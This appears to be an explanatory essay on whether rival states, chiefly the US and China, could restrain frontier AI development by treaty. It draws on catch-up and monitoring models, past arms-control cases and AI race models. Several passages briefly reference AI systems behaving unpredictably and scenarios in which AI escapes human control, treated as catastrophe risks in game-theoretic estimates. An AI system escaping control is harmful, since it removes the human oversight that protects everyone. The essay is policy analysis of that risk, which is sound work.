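# Restraining AI development by treaty without disarming alone: what dual-use agreements have shown

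## What restraint means and why states fear being alone in it

Under a restraint treaty, rival states would slow, cap or pause their work on the most capable AI systems, each on condition that the others do the same. The case for a treaty starts from the risk that if one government restrains only its own laboratories and hopes others will follow, it will hand the lead to a rival that carries on.

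The objection is most persuasive when it comes from someone who wants a slowdown. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he wrote that if democracies slow down on their own by more than their lead over China, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Qian's critique, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, opens with this passage.

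That lead is short. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, put it at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", a remark cited in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. On this reasoning, a state that restrains itself alone loses its lead, and a less careful government builds the dangerous system anyway. Beijing can reason the same way about Washington. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two AI powers, Gan (2026) treats this shared fear as the reason a mutual agreement is worth having.

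El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reported that by October 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed some kind of slowdown, after a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved in unpredictable and disturbing ways. It added that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing to pursue one.

### Restraint alone and restraint in return

Restraint is a deliberate limit that a state puts on AI development it could otherwise carry out, so a country that lacks the chips for a larger system is not restraining itself. The limit may be a slowdown, a cap or a pause, and these have different effects. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) takes as the standard case a cap on the compute (the number of calculations) that a developer may use to train one AI system. Finke notes that even a cap below current levels would not stop progress,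 because better data and algorithms would keep improving the systems under it.

If the United States adopts such a cap whatever China does, its restraint is unilateral. Its restraint is conditional if it announces the cap for one year and promises to renew it provided China announces a similar one, but it still moves first and has only China's word to rely on. Restraint becomes reciprocal when each side keeps its limit only while the other verifiably keeps its own. Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project that Gan tests with a model, is reciprocal. In it, the United States and China pause AI development in 2035, at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each declares its chips and data centres, and inspectors count the chips and audit the sites.

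Unilateral disarmament means giving up a capability while rivals keep or expand theirs, with nothing binding them in return, though opponents of a slowdown can apply the term to any of these forms of restraint. A leader six months ahead that slows down enough to lose two of those months has not disarmed, because it is still four months ahead. The term starts to fit when the slowdown sets the leader back by more than its lead, as Amodei argues.

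### What states promise in a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. A government can drop a policy announcement overnight, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which Finke quotes, it can withdraw from a treaty only as the treaty itself provides or with the consent of all the parties, with narrow exceptions. No international police force enforces these rules. Finke assumes that the great powers would keep an AI agreement mainly because breaking it would damage their reputations, which is a weak incentive when the technology is this valuable.

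States have made four kinds of promise that bear on AI:

| Kind of agreement | What states undertake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control | To keep a weapon, within agreed limits | The Washington Naval Treaty (1922), which capped battleships |
| Disarmament | To give up a weapon altogether | The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987), under which two states eliminated their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres |
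| Non-proliferation | Not to acquire a weapon that some others already have, or not to help others get it | The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons |
| Environmental protection | To change what their own industries make or emit | The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer |

An agreement on AI would combine features of several kinds of agreement. A shared cap on the two leading powers would be arms control, and keeping everyone else below it would be non-proliferation. The cost would fall on commercial firms, as it does in an environmental agreement. Finke similarly compares AI's worst-case danger to that of nuclear and biological weapons, and the income states would forgo to that lost under environmental regulation.

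The parties need not trust or like each other. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two founders of modern arms control theory, defined arms control in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic weapons while each kept the other under threat of destruction. Their shared interest in avoiding a war that neither could survive was enough for them to negotiate. Drawing on earlier work on cooperation, Gan adds that rivals reach agreement more easily when the common stake is large and the players are few, and that a pause between two AI powers would meet both conditions. Gan also acknowledges that such agreements are rare.

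The word "cooperation" can also make arms talks sound more well-meaning than they are. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a 2018 essay in the Texas National Security Review, distinguishes three aims that governments have pursued through such talks. Some want disarmament for its own sake. Others want stability, meaning limits on the weapons that make a first strike tempting. Others want an advantage over a rival. In the naval agreements between the world wars, for example, the United States and Britain imposed on Japan a ratio of ten to six in their own favour, while Germany and Japan cheated. The essay's main case, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, drew support from people with all three aims. A negotiator on AI should therefore expect each side to ask both whether a limit makes the world safer and who gains from it, and the answers can conflict.

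### Two dilemmas

Two ideas from the study of conflict explain why states that would both prefer restraint may still fail to reach it. The first is the security dilemma, whose classic treatment is the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A state arms in order to feel safe. Its neighbour can see the weapons but not the motive, so it arms too, and both end up less safe than they began, even if neither wants a war. AI can create the same problem, because a model that a government trains to find flaws in its own software before an attacker does can also be used to find flaws in other states' software.

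Jervis thought the dilemma was worst where attack is easier than defence and outsiders cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. *The Purposes of Arms Control* reports that scholars remain deeply divided over whether the balance between attack and defence has driven great powers to war, and that some doubt whether weapons can be classified as offensive or defensive at all.

The prisoner's dilemma is the second idea, and it adds temptation to fear. In the original story the police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, and so both confess and serve longer sentences than if both had kept silent. With two states and a choice between restraint and development, the outcomes look like this:

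| | State B restrains itself | State B develops |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains itself** | Both avoid the costs and dangers of a race, and neither gains on the other | B takes the lead and A falls behind |
| **State A develops** | A takes the lead and B falls behind | Both race, both bear the danger, and neither has a secure lead |

Whatever State B does, State A does better by developing AI. If B restrains itself, A can take the lead, and if B develops, A avoids falling behind. B reasons the same way, so both develop (bottom right in the table), although each would have preferred that both restrain themselves (top left).

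The argument depends on how each government ranks the four outcomes, and the ranking is open to dispute. A government that believed a race would probably end in catastrophe for everyone, including the winner, would not want to race against a rival that had stopped. It would still race if it expected the rival to do so. Fear alone could therefore keep both sides racing, but reassurance would help a great deal. In a true prisoner's dilemma, reassurance achieves nothing, because knowing that the other side will hold back only makes cheating safer.

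Unlike the prisoners, states can talk, watch each other, and choose again every month. Gan's model builds on these differences. In it, both states benefit from mutual restraint, but each still has an incentive to advance in secret, and an agreement holds only while each can detect the other's secret advances in time to respond. The model's payoffs are assumptions. Even where an agreement can hold, mutual racing is also a stable outcome, so restraint is not guaranteed.

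### A technology for coffee shops and cyberattacks

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, and often the same product serves both. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is an example. According to El Financiero, Bloomberg Businessweek had it build a website for a fictional coffee retailer, and Moonshot charged 11.91 dollars for the work. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the same model on 41 tasks in developing exploits, which are code that attackers use to take advantage of software flaws. The negotiators of 1922 could limit battleships without affecting the rest of the economy, but a limit on general AI models would also affect their civilian uses.

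A small number of companies lead AI development. The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (now called SpaceXAI). For China, The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) lists Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, and 80,000 Hours adds Tencent and ByteDance. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 counted 50 major American models and 30 Chinese ones in 2025, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The gap in hardware is much wider, with 80,000 Hours putting American computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's.

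### How far China trails

In the newest estimate, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, puts China six to seven months behind. Ahmed (2026) reported the estimate on 27 November 2026 in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The nine months in that article's headline is a projection of how wide the gap may become.

Other estimates of the lag in months are similar. Using an index combining many tests, Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 through December 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the US government's figure for a model it tested in April 2026. In July, CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall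 as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a lag of about six months.

Test scores give a very different impression. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence wrote on 5 October 2026 that the best Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind American ones, down from about 15 per cent earlier in the year. The Stanford index put the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March and described the gap as effectively closed.

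These figures contradict the others less than they seem to. The 3 per cent is the gap between 81.1 and 83.4 points on one test, LiveBench, and it does not show how long the follower will need to catch up. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, after newer American models came out. For a government weighing restraint, the lead in months matters more than the lead in points, because it fears that a rival will catch up in time.

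Estimating China's lag in months has a weakness, because both countries are advancing and learning from each other. Based on computing power alone, researchers cited by 80,000 Hours would expect China to be about 13 months behind. The actual gap is smaller in large part because of distillation, in which a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own on the answers. Without an advancing American model to copy, a Chinese laboratory might take longer than six months to close a six-month gap.

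Qian doubts that any number would settle how large a lead the United States needs before it slows down. People in Washington told Qian that the lead had to be larger, but none of them could say how large. They talked instead about China's advantages, such as generating about twice as much electricity as the United States. But China lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into computing, and a slowdown would not change that. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a standing argument against any regulation of the pace of AI development. The criticism is sound, because nobody can meet a condition that has not been defined. It does not affect Amodei's arithmetic, however. A lead of six or seven months is real but small, and a government that wants to slow down by more than that needs something from the other side.

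### The choices in order

Drafters must first decide what such an agreement will limit. It could limit the compute used in a training run, as in Finke's standard case, or the capability of the finished system, as in Plan A. This choice largely determines how the parties can check compliance, because inspectors can count chips in a building far more easily than they can establish what a model can do. Drafters must then decide which states to include. Finke imagines the NATO states and China as signatories, with weaker states outside the agreement that might later acquire enough chips to reach the cap. The parties also need to settle in advance how they will respond to a breach, since they will still be tempted to advance in secret after signing. Finally, they must agree at the outset when the limits will end, before either side knows who would gain from lifting them.

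## Working out what a state risks by slowing down alone

Before a government asks a rival for anything, it needs to know how much it can safely restrain itself alone. A leader that halts keeps its place until the follower catches up, so some slowdowns need not wait for a treaty. A preprint that Gan published in November 2026 offers a way to estimate how long catching up takes. Three episodes between 1969 and 1991 show how rivals reacted when one government restrained itself first.

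### Why a halted leader stays ahead longer than its lead suggests

The follower in Gan's model advances by doing its own research and by absorbing knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion can happen through distillation or theft, among other channels. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research adds the same amount of capability every month, while diffusion closes the same share of the remaining gap. Diffusion therefore brings large gains while the leader is far ahead and tiny ones once the follower has nearly caught up.

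If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after T* months:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

- T* is the catch-up time in months.
- G is the gap in capability at the moment the leader halts.
- a is the capability that the follower adds each month through its own research.
- δ (delta) is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month.
- u is the follower's monthly gain from diffusion at the moment of the halt, divided by its monthly gain from own research.
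- ln is the natural logarithm.

After the halt, the gap closes at a + δG per month, which falls as G shrinks. Solving for the time when the gap reaches zero gives T*.

Suppose the follower is 100 points behind, its own research adds 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.2 per cent of the remaining gap each month. The follower starts at 16.6 points a month, a pace that would cover 100 points in six months, so the leader is said to have a six-month lead. If the leader stops, however, the follower slows as the gap narrows, because diffusion adds less each month. After six months it still has 31 points to go and is moving at about 7.5 points a month, and by the end it is moving at little more than 3.4. Here u is 3.9 and the catch-up time is twelve months.

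A follower that learned nothing from the leader would close a six-month gap in six months. The doubling of that time to twelve months is an assumption in Gan's model. Gan took a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly twelve months from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much of the follower's progress must come from diffusion. The share is 94 per cent for a four-month lead, 80 per cent for a six-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead.

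Gan's full model adds growing stocks of chips and AI systems that speed up research. It covers a future period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which lasts 18 months if nobody slows down. As in the simpler model, the follower takes longer to catch up when more of its progress comes from diffusion. With a six-month lag, it catches up in 12.0 months if diffusion supplies 81 per cent of its initial progress, in 9.1 months at 61 per cent and in 7.6 months at 41 per cent.

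Nobody has measured this share for China. China's lag is only about half of what its computing power alone would predict, which suggests that diffusion matters a great deal. But Gan's main example probably makes the follower too weak. The follower's own research matches what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would produce, whereas 80,000 Hours puts the ratio of American to Chinese computing power at sixteen to one, which gives China about 6 per cent. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so China's research would run at a quarter of the American speed. That is close to the speed of the follower that catches up in 9.1 months. For a six-month American lead, nine months is therefore a more prudent planning figure than twelve, and it falls further as the follower's stock of chips grows.

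### Slowing without stopping

A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it still advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone, the follower never overtakes it, because the follower's gains from diffusion shrink to nothing as the gap closes and its own research is not fast enough to take it past the leader. If the leader advances more slowly than that, the follower eventually passes it, unless the leader completes its development first.

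In the example with 100 points, the leader could slow from 16.6 points a month to 3.4, about a fifth of its original speed, and stay in front indefinitely, but only by very little. If it halved its speed, its lead would settle at about 37 points, and the time it could halt without losing the lead would drop from twelve months to a little under seven. A government could therefore keep its lead while losing most of its time to react.

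In the full model, the leader can make what looks like an enormous slowdown and still keep its lead. At full speed it puts half its compute into capability research, and it could cut that share to 0.86 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. These figures depend on the same weak follower and on diminishing returns to compute. A stronger follower would raise the minimum share the leader needs to stay ahead.

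A follower that overtakes the leader may not stay ahead. In one of Gan's runs, the leader waits for 36 months and its rival passes it. The leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because the rival can no longer gain from the leader's advances once it is ahead, and the leader restarts with far more computing power. This should reassure a government only if the rival could do no serious damage while it was ahead.

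### When a safety rule at home raises the risk abroad

How a leading country slows down matters as much as how long it slows down. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 paper from the AI Futures Project, proposes several rules that the US government could impose on American laboratories without waiting for China. The simplest is a temporary pause. Another sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 per cent for serving customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. A third lets companies use only older models, perhaps nine months old, to automate their research. The most ambitious sets a ceiling on each company's risk, which independent assessors would estimate.

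Gan simulated versions of these rules in which a rival keeps racing. In the model, a catastrophe is a catastrophic failure of AI or a loss of control over it, and it can start in either country.

| What the leader does while its rival races | Chance of catastrophe | Part that starts in the rival's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Races too | 80% | 13 points |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety | 29% | 10 points |
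| Holds capability research to 5% of compute and gives safety 25% | 41% | 31 points |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers | 71% | 18 points |
| Automates research only with older models | 87% | 36 points |
| Keeps its own monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 47 points |

If the calculation leaves out the rival, the ceiling and the rule on older models cut the leader's chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 65 and 68 per cent respectively. When it includes a racing rival, both rules leave the world worse off than an open race would. They slow the leader most towards the end, when systems are most capable and each month is most dangerous. The rival uses those months to almost catch up, and two dangerous programmes then run side by side.

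This conflicts with the reasoning behind the proposals. AI Futures Project prefers the risk ceiling because it slows development late, when the danger is greatest and capable AI can help with safety research. It concedes that slowing down earlier may be better if rivals can easily steal or distil American models. It would also set the ceiling at a level that keeps the United States ahead of China, and relax it if China sped up. Gan's ceiling has no such adjustment, so the 97 per cent is evidence against a rigid ceiling but provides little evidence about a flexible one.

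The table also generously assumes that the first country to reach the final milestone ends the danger from the other's AI, for example by a defensive intervention. Without this assumption, the risk is 99 per cent in an open race, 94 per cent with the twelve-month pause and 86 per cent with the 5 per cent limit on capability research. Most of the pause's benefit disappears, and the limit on research becomes the better choice.

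All of this comes from a single preprint with illustrative inputs. The 75 per cent, for instance, comes from a worked example in which the AI Futures Project picked numbers to show how a risk threshold might work. These percentages are therefore not estimates of what would happen. The reasoning about catch-up is more reliable, since anyone can check the algebra. To apply it, a government would have to measure its lead and how much of the rival's progress comes from copying.

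### Buying more time

A leader can lengthen the catch-up time by slowing the rival's own research or by giving it less to copy. In the simple version of the model, with a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, a 10 per cent cut in either adds about 0.6 months. In the full model, Gan finds that cutting the rival's research speed by a quarter raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving diffusion raises it to 14.9. If the leader uses the extra time to extend its safety pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29 per cent to 24 per cent in the first case and 18 per cent in the second. Restrictions on hardware are the obvious way to slow the rival's research, and better protection of models and algorithms would reduce diffusion. Gan does not cover what either measure would cost or whether it could work.

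Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026) similarly aims to extend the American lead over China to buy more time to manage risks. AI Futures Project points out that an American slowdown also slows China to some extent, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil and less valuable secrets to steal. Gan's diffusion term represents the same effect, which is the main reason a state that slows down by no more than its lead loses less of that lead than the number of months implies.

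### What rivals did when one government went first

The model assumes that the rival will race whatever the other state does, but real rivals have sometimes responded to restraint by holding back themselves. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, examines three cases. In one of them, the rival carried on as before.

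On 6 August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, but it kept its whole arsenal and remained free to resume testing. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, renewed the moratorium several times over 19 months, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. He ended it after an American test in February 1987.

President Reagan objected that the Soviet Union had already finished its tests, so a joint halt would stop the United States from catching up. His government was building new nuclear weapons, while the Soviet programme had slowed. American officials also remembered that Nikita Khrushchev had begun a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly abandoned it three years later. And Gorbachev announced his own moratorium on television a day after writing to Reagan, which made it look like propaganda. It still revived talks on testing, and the two sides held a joint verification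 experiment in 1988 and in 1990 ratified two older treaties limiting tests.

President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons on 25 November 1969 looked like a much larger sacrifice. With no treaty in place, he gave up lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, confined research to defence and ordered plans for disposing of the stocks. He extended the renunciation to toxins in February 1970. The programme was serious. Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, describe a research laboratory at Fort Detrick and an open-air testing site at Dugway, and judge that both superpowers had advanced capabilities by the late 1960s.

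When Nixon gave up biological weapons, he kept the nuclear arsenal, defensive research and a large chemical arsenal, which he promised not to use first. His science advisers thought biological weapons slow, unreliable in the field and hard to store, and the National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great". According to Bidgood and Revill, Soviet diplomats moved towards the American position in 1970, and in August 1971 the two governments published identical drafts of what became the Biological Weapons Convention. But a senior Russian academic later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did, and the Soviet Union broke the convention with a large secret programme. The United States could accept that risk because its security rested on nuclear weapons. It is hard to say what would give the same protection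 to a government that paused its most capable AI.

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for the battlefield) from its surface ships and attack submarines, and cancel several new missiles. He would do so whether or not Moscow followed, though he challenged it to take similar steps, and it answered eight days later. He kept most of the long-range arsenal, and the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* notes that the pledge on ships covered only "normal circumstances", which implied a right to redeploy in a crisis.

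Gorbachev replied on 5 October. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles, to take tactical weapons off ships, and to stand down 503 long-range missiles. Bush and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, each announced a further round in January 1992. Koch (2018) records in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest numerical cut in so short a time. According to the National Security Archive (2016), Bush's package included proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier.

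The pledges to cut tactical nuclear weapons were quick to make, but Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, describes them as politically rather than legally binding, with no means of verification. The United States and Russia never turned the cuts into a treaty.

Several differences help explain why Moscow responded in 1991 when Washington had not in 1985. Relations were far warmer, and Bush sent an envoy to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before going on television. The Soviet economy was in crisis, and one official put the savings from the Soviet cuts at 11 billion roubles. Bush also had urgent reasons to act, because a failed coup that August had raised fears about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Both countries had also completed their latest build-up. Bidgood and Revill suggest that one-sided steps work better once weapons development has levelled off, although they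 caution against generalising from three cases. In this respect, frontier AI in 2026 resembles 1985 more than 1991. The two rival countries are still building, and each can suspect the other of proposing a halt when it would benefit most.

### Is a pause within the lead disarmament?

The case against acting alone starts with the value of being first. Anthropic argues that the outcome depends in part on where the most capable systems are built first, because the political system there will shape the rules for everyone. If that is right, a leading state that misjudges its lead may not be able to recover, and the lead is easy to misjudge. China's lag has ranged from four to fourteen months in Epoch AI's figures, and public models may not show how far a rival has got in private. A lead is also useful in negotiations, as Noahpinion stresses, and a government that pauses alone gives up part of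 it before talks begin.

The reply is that a halt is not disarmament if the government can call it off and it ends before the follower could catch up, because the government stays ahead throughout. Its lead shrinks quickly at first. In the example with a 100-point lead, the leader loses 41 points in a three-month halt, though the follower would still need nine more months to draw level. The loss is temporary if the leader returns to its old speed, because a follower that has come closer has less to copy. The leader then recovers about half of the lost ground in five months.

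A pause shorter than the time a rival needs to catch up isn't unilateral disarmament, provided that the government has estimated its lead cautiously and can really restart. But the rival may not respond. Bidgood and Revill advise states that want a response to choose steps that require real sacrifice and are hard to reverse, since rivals dismiss easy ones as propaganda. A short pause is safe for the leader because it gives up little and can be reversed, and this also makes it unconvincing to the rival. A government can reasonably use one to gain a few months for safety research or to open a conversation. To pause for longer than the rival needs to catch up, it needs the rival to hold back too.

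## Testing whether both rivals would gain from a joint limit

A government will sign a joint limit only if it expects to do better under the limit than in a race, and will keep it only if complying benefits it more than cheating. Gan makes both conditions calculable by assigning a value to each of the four combinations of two states' choices.

### Four outcomes and their order

For either state, the four outcomes are joint restraint (C), a breakout that the rival does not answer (T), a race (R), and waiting while the rival advances (S). In Gan's worked example both states value them alike:

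| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **This state pauses** | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| **This state advances** | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

The order is T > C > R > S, which is again the prisoner's dilemma, where each state does better by advancing whatever its rival does. Without checks, both states therefore race and get 1.0 each instead of 2.5.

If C is instead larger than T, while R is still larger than S, each state wants to do whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither state gains by cheating, so trust is enough, though inspections would still help to build it.

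Gan values survival at 1 for each state and full strategic control at another 4. A state gets full control if its breakout goes unanswered, and half after joint restraint or a race. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither state advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Joint restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Joint restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, with 0.9 of the difference coming from lower risk and 0.6 from money saved.

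These inputs are illustrative, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. Changing the inputs can reverse the order of T and C. If the risk from one state advancing alone were above 34 per cent, rather than 20, the same formula would put T below C, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. The temptation to break out therefore depends on where the danger comes from. If the technology itself is dangerous, a state gains little by breaking out, because one reckless programme is nearly as dangerous as two. The temptation remains if the danger comes mainly from competition, because a state that has broken away from a paused rival can then proceed carefully.

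### How much monitoring deters, and how much states will pay for

If T is larger than C, something has to make cheating a bad bet. Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times a month that inspectors would expose a state that was cheating. A finding is useful only within the response window of w months, while the other state can still restart its own programme. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in a race and gets R. One who escapes gets T. The chance of escaping is e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay if

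(1 − e^(−mw)) × R + e^(−mw) × T ≤ C

Solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ln((T − R) / (C − R)) / w

This holds only if the threat to restart is believable. The upper limit is simpler. If each unit of m costs a state k, restraint is worth C − km to it, and it will refuse to join if that is less than R. The most monitoring it will pay for is therefore

m ≤ (C − R) / k

In the example, T − R is 2.2 and C − R is 1.5, and the logarithm of their ratio is 0.383. With a response window of 12 months, deterrence therefore needs 0.032 findings a month. At Gan's unit cost of 27, each state will pay for up to 0.056 findings a month, which is more than deterrence needs, so an agreement is possible. At 0.032 findings a month, each state spends 0.86 on monitoring and keeps 1.64, more than the 1.0 it would get from a race.

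At the lower figure, inspectors would take 31 months on average to expose a cheat that needs only 12 to succeed, which gives them about a 32 per cent chance of exposing it in time. Success would raise the cheat's payoff by 0.7, from 2.5 to 3.2, while exposure would lower it by 1.5, to 1.0. A 68 per cent chance of the gain and a 32 per cent chance of the loss roughly cancel out, so slightly better monitoring makes complying the better choice.

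A government that has decided to break out anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would require 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either party is willing to pay for. The most monitoring they would pay for gives a 49 per cent chance of catching such a government. At these prices, monitoring deters a government that weighs the odds but offers weak protection against one that is desperate or sure it won't be caught.

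The result in the example holds only narrowly. If the unit cost rises above 47, or the response window falls below 6.9 months, no level of monitoring both deters cheating and is worth its cost. A follower that needs nine months to catch up, the more prudent planning figure for China, is above the 6.9-month threshold at the start of a pause. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is below it. For two states that are already level, Gan asks how long a lead a breakout would need to create to decide the contest. An agreement can at least begin if the answer is nine months, but none can hold if six months is enough.

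The weaker state is harder to satisfy when the rivals have unequal prospects. If the leader expects 60 per cent of control from a race, and a joint pause preserves that share, the follower has less to gain from restraint and more to gain from a breakout, so the response window it requires rises from 6.9 to 11.2 months.

Gan gets these results from a much simplified model. Each government chooses only once, and findings are always true and public. The model counts the resources used for monitoring but not the secrets inspectors might learn. Gan expects repeated renewals to make cooperation easier and false alarms to make it harder.

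### How dangerous the race is

The value of R depends on how much safety the racers give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first well-known model of this. Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, so at full enmity a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

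The model has three versions, which differ in what the teams know. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that ability can count for twice as much as cutting every corner, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
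| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between rivals helps, but having more competing teams makes things worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) in 37 countries. Only a handful of companies lead today, however.

Surprisingly, more knowledge can lead teams to take more risks. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, while one that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to. When every team knows where all the others stand, a leader with a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay in front. This complicates treaty design, because a treaty depends on rivals showing each other what they have.

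Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to improve the chance of winning. When luck plays a large part, knowing the rival's capabilities makes the race safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. In their worked example, knowing becomes more dangerous than not knowing only when the lead a state could gain by giving up a tenth of its possible precautions brings about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

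In one of their historical cases, the United States built missiles as fast as it could because it did not know how few the Soviet Union had. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Their example of the opposite danger is the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, also in 1957. After this public demonstration by a close rival, Eisenhower gave priority to an American satellite programme that he had allowed to drift. Emery-Xu and colleagues use one case for each combination of a large or small gap and open or secret capabilities, so the cases illustrate the model but do not test it.

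Neither model lets the racers stop together, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does. Its two AI firms watch each other, choose their speed at every moment and can halt at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, and the danger grows as the leading firm moves further beyond it. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, racing and lasting joint restraint are both stable, as in an assurance game. When the danger is high, only restraint is stable, even without a treaty. The firms care about a disaster only because it would cost them profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

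In their model, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result because teams in their older model choose their level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. If teams can instead respond month by month, seeing the rival's progress lets each match a halt or respond to an advance. A working treaty is more like this second situation, so openness should help while the treaty lasts. If it collapsed between close rivals in a decisive race, each would start racing again with a good idea of how close the other was, which is the worst case in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

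*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also offers some evidence, from human players. Paired participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind whose risk built up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Their unsafe choices stemmed from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as a taste for risk. That fits the idea that reassurance can change behaviour. But each player bore only their own risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm both sides.

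### Do governments think the danger is large?

In their preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculated how bad a catastrophe must look before a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interest. Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability in nearly every economically relevant field. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, its AI has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. They measure the harm from losing control relative to the value of winning safely.

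Take two equally capable states, a winner who gains everything and little doubt about who will win. The formulas then give two thresholds:

- If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above 8.9 times, each will pause whatever the other does.

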